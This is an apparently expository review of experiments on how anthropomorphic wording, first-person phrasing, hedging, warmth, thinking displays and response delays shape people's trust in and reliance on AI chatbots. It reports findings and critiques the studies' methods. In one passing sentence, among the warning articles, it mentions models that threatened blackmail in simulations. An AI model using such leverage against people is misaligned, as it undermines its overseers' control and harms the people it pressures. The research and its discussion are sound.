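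Participants' comments may explain why the verbs mattered so little. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less harm. One chose a recommender for hobbies over one for finances because the stakes were lower, and another preferred to let AI transport goods rather than people. Others reasoned that computers handle numbers better than text. These judgments all depend on what a product does, which participants could learn from either pitch. The comments also show a weakness of the forced choice, which gives the same even split whether people trust both products or neither.

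### The same articles with different verbs

An 80-word pitch may be too short to change anyone's mind. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read. They took published articles about language models, including OpenAI's announcement of its early reasoning model o1-preview, and articles about recommendation systems, which suggest videos or purchases. They edited each set into two versions with the same content.

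The anthropomorphic version describes the system as acting by itself, with verbs that usually describe people. In the plain version, people use the system as a tool, or a more neutral verb replaces the human one, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of "thinking" about it. For example, the anthropomorphic version states that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

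The participants were adults in the United States with no background in computer science. They answered questions about AI, read one of the packets, took a short test on each article, and answered questions about AI again. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine test questions right, which left 815 people who had evidently read the text. They calculated how much the answers had changed for each packet, then compared the two versions.

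None of the questions were about whether participants trusted a particular system. They covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, whether AI will match or replace experts such as doctors and teachers, how effective safety testing can be, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues derived 13 outcomes from the answers, including one that is the average of six others.

Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. A factor of 6 in favor of no effect means the data are six times as probable without an effect as with one. They treated any factor below 3 in either direction as inconclusive.

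When both technologies were pooled, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six. The question about teachers again came closest to showing an effect. Agreement that AI will match them rose four percentage points among people who read the anthropomorphic articles and fell one point among those who read the plain ones.

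The wording also had almost no effect on whom participants held responsible for harm. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) in six short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. On average, they held the user most responsible and the AI system, with a mean rank of about 2.2, least responsible. After the articles on language models, the AI system's mean rank moved by 0.01 for readers of the anthropomorphic version and by 0.07 for readers of the plain one. The pooled results for all three parties favored no effect by factors of 6.4 to 7.3.

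So articles that described models as making decisions did not lead people to rank the model higher. But a ranking records only order, so it would show no change if someone blamed the AI system much more after reading but still ranked it below the user and the developer.

A separate task tested whether people pick up the language they read. Participants described a pictured conversation with a chatbot in their own words, and Hou and colleagues counted the anthropomorphic phrases. People who had just read several pages describing language models as thinking used such phrases no more often than those who had read the other version, and the evidence against any difference was strong (a Bayes factor of 18).

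Hou and colleagues also tested whether one reading session could change anyone's views, since otherwise the null results would mean little. Another group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a report on models that threatened blackmail in simulations. On a five-point scale, their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points (Bayes factor about 147,000) and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 (Bayes factor about 37). For three other outcomes, including the rankings of users and developers, the evidence favored no change, and for the remaining eight it was inconclusive. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which could have caused a shift by itself, but confidence in testing rose in the other four groups.

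The warning articles also show that the main comparison was too coarse to rule out small effects. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if one exists. For the five-point questions, Hou and colleagues used a bell curve of possible effects with a standard deviation of half a point, which is larger than the effect of the warning articles on any question. Data can be strong evidence against effects of that size and still be compatible with an effect of a tenth of a point. When they halved the expected size, the data still favored no effect by a factor of 3 or more for only two of the 13 language model outcomes, down from seven.

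This design also would not detect an effect that builds up over years, because participants read the articles once and answered immediately. By 2026, both groups must already have seen AI described as thinking, learning and deciding many times, and 89% of participants had used a chatbot. The experiment therefore compares people who had just read more of this language with people who had just read articles without it. Hou and colleagues point out that even a small shift could matter if it happened to millions of readers.

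### A toddler, a salesman and a companion

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) found a larger effect from a much shorter text. Each participant read a single sentence comparing a travel-planning chatbot to a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional", then used the bot to book flights and a hotel. Customer-service workers secretly wrote all the replies without knowing which description a participant had read, so everyone received service of the same quality.

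Before the conversation, people rated the likely usability of a bot with one of the two low-competence descriptions at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for a bot with a high-competence description. After the conversation, they rated the bot higher if it had a low-competence description, at 4.02 compared with 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using it, with an average rating of 4.25 compared with 3.42. Khadpe and colleagues explain that people judge a service against what they expected from it, so ordinary competence impresses them in a bot described as a toddler but disappoints them in one described as a professional.

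In a follow-up with five descriptions, willingness to use the bot fell from 4.42 for the toddler description to 3.35 for the trained professional. Most of the drop came between the toddler and the next description, and the other four did not differ reliably from one another. Another 80 people, who read a description without using any bot, were more interested in trying the service when the description suggested high competence (an average of 2.95) than low competence (1.50). The same description can therefore attract people to a product and make them like it less once they have used it.

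The groups were small, with 20 to 30 people for each description in the first two experiments. The hidden workers also performed at a human level, so they easily exceeded the expectations set by comparing the bot to a toddler. A bot that made serious mistakes might not have benefited from low expectations. Khadpe and colleagues asked about usability and future use but did not measure trust. If the word "thinking" makes people expect more competence, their results suggest that it would attract new users and disappoint them later, but they didn't test that word.

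In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, they told one group that the program had no motives and only completed text, a second that it had been trained to have empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Everyone then talked to the bot for 10 to 30 minutes and judged it as a mental health companion.

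In one study, 160 people talked to the same bot, which was based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Those who expected a caring bot rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.59 for those who expected a text-completion program without motives and 3.81 for those who expected manipulation. The group that expected a caring bot also thought more highly of its mental health advice. Whether describing the bot as having motives raised trust depended on which motive people heard about.

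Another 150 people talked to a version of ELIZA, and the planted beliefs made no difference to their trust in it. Scientific American takes this to mean that more complex AI reflects people's expectations more strongly. The result could equally be explained by ELIZA's poor quality. All three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7 and found it extremely repetitive, so negative expectations could hardly lower the scores, and positive expectations would have had to outweigh the program's obvious flaws to raise them.

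Pataranutaporn also describes a feedback loop in which people who expect a caring bot write to it more warmly and the bot replies more warmly. Conversations did become more negative over time among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative. But that analysis grouped participants by the motive they perceived afterward, not by what they had heard at the start, so a conversation that was going badly could have persuaded someone that the bot was manipulative. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, where human workers gave neutral replies, the descriptions had no detectable effect on the kinds of words people used.

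*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment about language models. In November 2024, 470 people watched either one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. In the middle, one explained how a model generates text, another explained which tasks such tools are good for, and the third presented models as potential social companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

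People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale across 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference was about half a point for both cognitive capacities (5.00 and 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 and 1.62). Participants in every group gave low ratings to the idea that a model gets tired. The video had mentioned five of the capacities, but the effect remained when those were left out, so viewers generalized beyond what they had heard. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in August 2025 with new participants and ten of the capacities, and found the same effect.

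Chen and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the output of language models. Average trust was lowest, at 4.31 out of 7, among those who had watched the video presenting the models as companions, and highest, at 4.77, among those who had watched the video presenting them as tools. Critics of anthropomorphic language would expect the opposite, although describing a model as a companion isn't quite the same as describing it as thinking. People may prefer to get facts from a tool even if they want a companion for its company.

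### Is it the verb or the claim?

In the studies that changed opinions, the descriptions gave people different information about the system. People could reasonably expect more mistakes from a bot that resembles a toddler than from one that resembles a professional, and bad advice from a manipulative bot. Inie and colleagues and Hou and colleagues tried to keep the facts the same and change only the wording. Readers may respond to claims about what a system can do or wants to do, but take "the model thinks about the problem" as another way of saying that it processes the problem.

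Hou and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since new information about danger changed some opinions in the same session in which new verbs changed none. The comparison is imperfect because the warning articles were also more alarming and quoted well-known scientists. The amount of text, at least, doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ, since Khadpe and colleagues found an effect with a single phrase and Hou and colleagues found none with several pages of human verbs.

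*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reports a more specific test, in which the labels came with definitions. Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because they think that trust requires goodwill or moral sensitivity and that machines have neither. Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three scenarios about software that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The scenarios were identical except for the label.

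The label made no clear difference to how much people blamed the AI, how far they held it accountable, or how confident they would feel driving with it. Average blame, for example, was 3.50 out of 5 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable". Participants also rated eight general statements about AI in cars, and the groups differed on two. Those who had read about trustworthy AI agreed more that such technology would be easy to learn, but this result only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.048), and one of the eight tests might do so by chance. They also agreed more that it cares about people's well-being, a much clearer result (p = 0.003).

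The clearest difference between the groups concerned caring, but the definition of trustworthy AI had included the idea that it "should care about ethical norms", as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge. The groups did not differ on a statement about whether AI in cars acts in the user's interest, which is closer to trust itself.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. One is that the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked the most direct question, whether language models know, remember and intend, but Hou and colleagues, who ran the largest study of real articles, did not. If the anthropomorphic articles convinced some readers that language models literally think, none of that study's 13 outcomes would have recorded it.

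Familiarity might matter too. Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general, on which most people already had opinions, whereas Khadpe and colleagues introduced a bot that was new to participants. But the products in Inie and colleagues' study were also new to participants, and the verbs still made no overall difference.

It can also be hard to separate a verb from the claim it makes. If a company writes that its new model "thinks longer" before answering, the phrase tells readers that the program does more computing, so an editor who removes the human verb has to decide how much of that information to keep. The plain texts still contain some human vocabulary as well, because no readable article about AI avoids it entirely. Both problems reduce the contrast between the versions, which makes a null result more likely.

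An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying verbs and claims independently. One group would read that a model thinks about medical questions and gets 90% of them right, and another that it processes them and gets 90% right. Two more groups would read the same sentences with 60%. If the claims are what affect trust, it should vary with the percentage but not with the verb. The explanation based on claims fits most of the results, but none of these studies tested it this way, so it rests largely on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways.

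### From opinions to wrong answers

Inie and colleagues' participants chose between products that didn't exist, and Hou and colleagues' participants gave opinions about society, so neither study can show whether people who have read that a model thinks will accept its wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this in their second experiment, with 604 people. After watching one of the videos or none, participants answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question, they saw an answer and a short explanation attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Half of the explanations, split equally between right and wrong answers, were self-contradictory. For example, one included the claims that scuba divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving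 is completely banned in the area.

The companion video again led people to credit language models with more of a mind, but it did not noticeably change how often they gave the same answer as Theta. Agreement was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the one about machines, 74.4% after the one about tools and 75.8% without a video. Chen and colleagues had expected the videos to have a larger effect.

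The video about machines made people more sensitive to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement was 85% when the explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. After the video about machines, the figures were 87% and 57%. Unlike a change of verb, that video gave viewers a reason to expect fluent nonsense, because it explained how a model generates text. The added sensitivity did not necessarily make viewers more accurate, because half of the self-contradictory explanations accompanied right answers.

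Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. Among people who had watched it, those who rated the cognitive capacities of language models before working with Theta gave an average of 5.83 out of 7, compared with 5.41 for those who worked with Theta first. An hour with a chatbot that contradicts itself may influence people's views of it more than anything they have read or watched about it. However, Theta was unreliable by design, and an ordinary product would contradict itself less often.

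Even this experiment measured overreliance only indirectly, because participants gave no answer of their own before they saw Theta's. They agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones, probably because some questions invite a common mistake. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the videos affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently, since they had chosen questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. Overall agreement hardly varied, so the companion video could have led people to accept many more wrong answers only if it had also led them to reject a similar number of right ones.

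## Does a system that says "I" win more trust?

Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes the text of most AI models as first-person, informal and conversational. In the largest direct test of the pronoun, replacing "I" with "the system" did not change how human-like or how trustworthy overall people found a system. A first-person expression of doubt had a clearer effect, making people agree with the system less.

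### "Here's what I found"

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of "I" on 2,165 adults in the United States. Each participant put 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model but gave scripted answers. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants only read the answers or also heard a synthetic voice speak them.

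After each answer, participants rated its accuracy, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated the system as a whole.

| Rating | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the system | Higher | None detected |
| Trustworthiness of the system | None detected | None detected |
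| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | None overall; higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Risk of relying on the answers | None detected | None overall; lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check the answers | None overall | None overall |

The effects on accuracy ratings were small. In the fitted model, a voice raised the odds of a higher rating by about 20%. The pronoun "I" raised those odds by roughly 10% for answers about medication and lowered them by roughly 7% for those about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the detailed medication answers sound like an expert's and the career answers sound like personal opinion.

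The published analysis makes these accuracy results look more certain than they are. It reports a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate) of 0.004 for the voice effect. Participants differed enough from one another that the figure should be about 0.03, as it is for the voice effect on risk ratings in the same analysis. With the larger figure, the voice effect is still about three times its standard error. The pronoun effects for medication and careers are only about twice their standard errors, which is weak evidence because five topics gave five chances to find an effect. The risk ratings show the same pattern for the same two topics, so the pattern may be real.

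The test was also mild. Participants saw the same opening phrase 20 times and, as Cohn and colleagues point out, may have stopped reading it, whereas the voice continued through the whole answer. A chatbot that uses "I" throughout a long conversation might have more influence.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, used the same design with 1,530 adults and found the same pattern. The voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy, while "I" had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older generations did, but did not react differently to the voice or the pronoun. Participants again used an imitation of a language model, so the results aren't evidence about newer models.

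### Doubt in the first person

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four of them right and four wrong. The first of these three groups saw the answers without any expression of doubt. For the second, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

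People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 81% of the time, and 64% of their answers were right. People who saw first-person hedges matched the AI 75% of the time and were right 73% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the figures were 78% and 68%. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. People without AI did best, at 74%, probably because they used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

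An exploratory analysis separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the table, the first two columns of numbers are derived from the percentages that Kim and colleagues report, and the last two show the calculated discrimination (d') and acceptance bias (c). The values are rough because the percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
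|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people less willing to accept an answer but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. That is what one would expect from hedges placed at random, which carry no information about which answers are wrong. More surprisingly, this group also accepted fewer wrong answers when there was no hedge, 56% compared with 67% in the group that never saw one. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions made people check the others more carefully. But each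 group had only about 100 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that first-person hedges had a stronger effect than impersonal ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. The impersonal hedge also lowered agreement more, from 85% to 71%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%, a drop that could be due to chance.

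The two phrasings differed most clearly in how much people wanted to use the system. On a five-point scale, this averaged 2.91 in the first-person group ("I'm not sure") and 3.36 in the impersonal group ("it's not clear"). In the first-person group, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where more people thought that the sources conflicted or the question was hard. First-person phrasing may therefore have made people less willing to use the system because more of them blamed it for the uncertainty.

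Neither phrasing changed how human-like people found the system. "I'm not sure" attributes a state of mind to software, yet people who saw it relied less on wrong answers. A designer who removed all anthropomorphic language would therefore also remove a phrase that reduced overreliance. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person expressions of confidence might increase it.

Doubt also makes people's final answers less accurate when the system is usually right. If the system answered nine questions in ten correctly and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, adding an impersonal hedge at random would lower their accuracy from 89% to 80%, and a first-person hedge would lower it from 87% to 85%. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could avoid most of this loss, but Kim and colleagues did not test them.

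### Do people who attribute a mind to a chatbot follow its advice?

People attribute very different amounts of mind to the same chatbot. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked whether people who attribute more mind to a chatbot also take more of its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labeled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, and 62% of them were right, about the same share as among the participants' own first answers.

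Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental states, which fell into two groups. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence (capacities such as memory, planning and reasoning) and 12 for experience (states such as happiness, fear and guilt).

Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among those who attributed little experience to it, each additional 10 points in their intelligence rating was associated with changing their answer about 3 percentage points more often when ChatGPT disagreed with them. Participants who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had a weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times as probable if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one.

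People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more, which questionnaires alone would not have shown.

Participants changed their answer in 58% of disagreements, but their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. Together with the other averages, these figures imply that they accepted about 60% of the right advice that contradicted them and about 57% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. People who attribute more intelligence to a chatbot may simply accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

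### Why the correlation doesn't show that wording causes trust

Colombatto and colleagues gave everyone the same introduction to ChatGPT and the same form of advice, so differences in wording can't explain why some participants followed the advice more than others. The result for intelligence therefore doesn't show that critics of labels such as "Thinking" are right, even though reasoning and planning are among the capacities such labels suggest.

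Other differences between participants could explain both their ratings and their behavior. A person who has found ChatGPT accurate at work may call it intelligent and follow its advice for that reason. Companion app use could be another such difference, since frequent users of apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. Following a chatbot's advice twenty times could also lead people to conclude that it must be intelligent, but there was little sign of this, as average intelligence ratings were about the same before and after the task.

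In Cohn and colleagues' experiment on the voice and the pronoun, participants who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, and the correlation was statistically very strong. Yet adding a voice made the system seem more human-like without detectably making it seem more trustworthy, which shows how misleading such a correlation can be. Part of the correlation came from the questionnaire itself, because one of the five items measuring human-likeness was about whether the system seemed competent. The voice's effect on human-likeness was also modest, so the experiment could have missed a small rise in trustworthiness. Chen and colleagues' video experiment had a similar result, in that people attributed more mental capacities to language models but did not noticeably agree with one more often.

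In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues tested what causes trust by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to reply with low, medium or high warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. The 58 people in this part of the study, mostly young adults, talked to every version. Going from low to high warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no detectable effect on human-likeness.

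This fits the difference between intelligence and experience in Colombatto and colleagues' data, and here the chatbot's behavior caused the change. But the instructions changed the quality of the replies, so it was sensible to trust the less competent versions less. A label might change beliefs about competence without changing the replies, but Kadambi and colleagues did not test that.

### Human-like style in newer chatbots

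Later experiments tested human-like style with newer models, but they changed several features at once and never tested "I" by itself. The largest, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth and empathy. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a factual tone.

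People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but no higher for intelligence or competence. They also wrote more messages to it. Then they played a game in which they received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to both versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences.

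The game measures whether people expect the AI to share. Someone might expect a friendly chatbot to keep the points and still believe what it says about medicines, so the result doesn't show whether human-like style increases reliance on wrong answers.

The effect may also have varied by country, which the average does not show. In Brazil, human-like design raised the trust that people reported. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version with the human-like name and writing style but no added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because each version had only about 100 users per country, and testing several outcomes in six countries makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. An earlier part of the study, with 1,100 people in ten countries, found large differences between countries in how human-like people considered the same chatbot.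 The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

Two experiments on warmth came closer to measuring reliance, but their results differed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a warm or neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web or ask another AI to check its answers. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and some never checked.

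The same three researchers found no detectable effect of warmth on reliance in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In the study, 407 people decided whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, either neutrally or with greetings, praise and emojis. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to either version. People's confidence in the experts shifted most when the assistant was neutral and did not refer to their background.

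The budget question had no right answer, so following the assistant was not necessarily overreliance. People who trusted the assistant more followed it more, but the researchers found no sign that its warmth affected decisions by changing how much people trusted it.

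## What do a thinking display and a longer wait do to users' impressions?

A reasoning model takes longer to answer because it generates a trace first, and users see the thinking display while they wait. The display and the wait could each change what users think of an answer, even if its words stay the same. Researchers first found such an effect on mock travel websites, long before chatbots displayed any thinking.

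### The labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built a copy of a travel website and had 266 people search for the same trip. Some people got the results at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or one with a changing list of the airline sites the program was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone then saw the same flights at the same prices.

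People who watched the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for people who watched only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, with or without the list.

In another experiment, 118 people searched on two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it displayed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds. Buell and Norton call it the "labor illusion" when a display of work leads people to value a service more, even though the results are identical.

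They attribute the higher ratings to gratitude, because people who see a service making an effort for them feel that they owe it something. Being told how much work the program would do had less effect than watching it work. Some participants read a list of about 100 sites before the search and then saw only a progress bar while they waited. They believed that the program had searched more sites (53 on average) than people who watched it work believed (28), yet they valued the service less (4.49 versus 5.13). In a further experiment, searching 36 sites rather than 3 made no reliable difference. But that experiment had only 116 participants in four groups, and the display clearly raised ratings only when the program searched 36 sites, so the amount of work may matter a little.

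The effect reversed when the result was bad. An imitation dating site showed people a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. When the photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated the site's value at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for people who got the match at once. Visible effort seems to have made the poor result more disappointing.

People can judge a photo at a glance, but someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines may not notice that the answer is wrong. They would then have no reason to be disappointed, and visible effort might raise their opinion of a wrong answer as much as of a right one. Buell and Norton did not test results whose quality people couldn't judge.

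### Five seconds of stated intentions

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a thinking display on a chatbot in *Watching AI Think*. Each of 234 people in the United States described a habit they wanted to change and a recent upsetting situation, and received short advice on each. One group saw only the advice. The other two first saw a five-second panel with an animation and one or two sentences about the chatbot's intentions. One of these groups read that the chatbot aimed to give emotional support, and the other read that it aimed to give expert guidance based on evidence.

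OpenAI's GPT-4o generated both the advice and the panel text, using a separate prompt for each. The instructions for the advice were the same in all three groups. The panel text described the chatbot's aims and contained no steps toward the advice, so it was not a reasoning trace.

In the table, an asterisk marks a reliable difference from the group without a panel.

| Average rating | No panel | Emotional panel | Expertise panel |
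|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6* |
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6* | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71* | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Wish to use the chatbot again (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

Only one of the four items in the "understanding and trust" score, which rose ten points, measures whether users trusted the chatbot. The other three measure whether users thought it understood their goals, needs and intentions, so the gain may not reflect more trust. Competence ratings, which seem closer to a belief that the advice is right, did not change reliably.

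The control group is also a problem, because the panel lasted five seconds and Cox and colleagues report no matching pause for people who saw no panel. Their comparison with this group therefore mixes the effect of the text with the effects of the animation and the wait. Participants' comments suggest that the wait itself mattered. One person wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding", which gave them confidence, while another was irritated that it took so long.

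The two panels lasted equally long, so comparing them isolates the effect of their text. People rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive after the emotional panel than after the expertise panel (49.1 and 39.2 out of 100, p = 0.047), which means the words had some effect of their own. Ratings of understanding and trust did not differ reliably between the two panels. The increase in those ratings could have come from the expert wording, the pause or both.

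Schmidmaier and colleagues (2025) gave a mental health chatbot a display of short inner reactions, such as "That makes me sad", near the box where users type. In their experiment with 188 people, this display also raised perceived empathy, by 14.7%.

Thinking displays can also backfire, as happened with the dating site. Some participants in Cox and colleagues' study expected personal, carefully considered advice after seeing the panel, then received a plain sentence or two. One person in the expertise group complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Khadpe and colleagues found similar disappointment when they described a travel chatbot as a trained professional. A display that raises expectations may improve users' impressions of a good answer but worsen their impressions of a visibly thin one.

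### Waiting without a label

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether waiting time alone affects users. They had 240 American adults, all regular users of AI assistants, complete three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some participants did writing tasks, such as composing a slogan, and others worked on advice, such as a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. Depending on the group, each answer began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then appeared at a fixed speed. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited.

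People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44), but the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either of the others on usefulness. The delay had no detectable effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust in the information.

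These are small differences among very favorable ratings. NYU Tandon's article about the study, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, makes a stronger claim, quoting Tan as saying that timing "shapes how intelligence is perceived". Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, and about 45% said it made little or no difference. Others suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits.

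According to the program's log, participants sent about as many prompts after waits of 20 seconds as after waits of 2 seconds, and they copied text, pasted it and started new chats about as often. But they had assigned tasks to finish, so they were less free to give up than ordinary users.

A longer wait can also worsen users' impressions. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment with virtual agents, which are computer-generated characters that hold a conversation. Most participants said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. Longer delays also reduced trust and willingness to continue. The effect of a wait probably depends on what people are used to. Buell and Norton found that the benefit of visible work faded sooner on the dating site than on the travel site, and they suggest this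 is because real dating sites return results faster.

These studies don't show what the word "thinking" adds to a pause, because Tan and colleagues didn't use it and Cox and colleagues always combined it with other elements. Tan and colleagues cite a closer test by Zhang and colleagues, in which showing the message "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust and perceived transparency. An experiment that varied the length of the wait and the presence of a label independently would separate their effects.

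### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

A much larger study used the behavior of visitors to compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to replay the stored answer or have the model write a new one.

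New answers were streamed, meaning that the text appeared gradually as the model generated it. The site's developers had meant the replays to look similar, but a software fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, realized that this fault had created an experiment, because visitors saw the text appear gradually or almost at once by chance.

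In 1,005 votes that picked a winner, replaying a stored answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points among answers to the same prompt, with a margin of error of about nine points. Of the stored texts, 265 had received such votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when visitors saw them streamed and 29% when they appeared at once.

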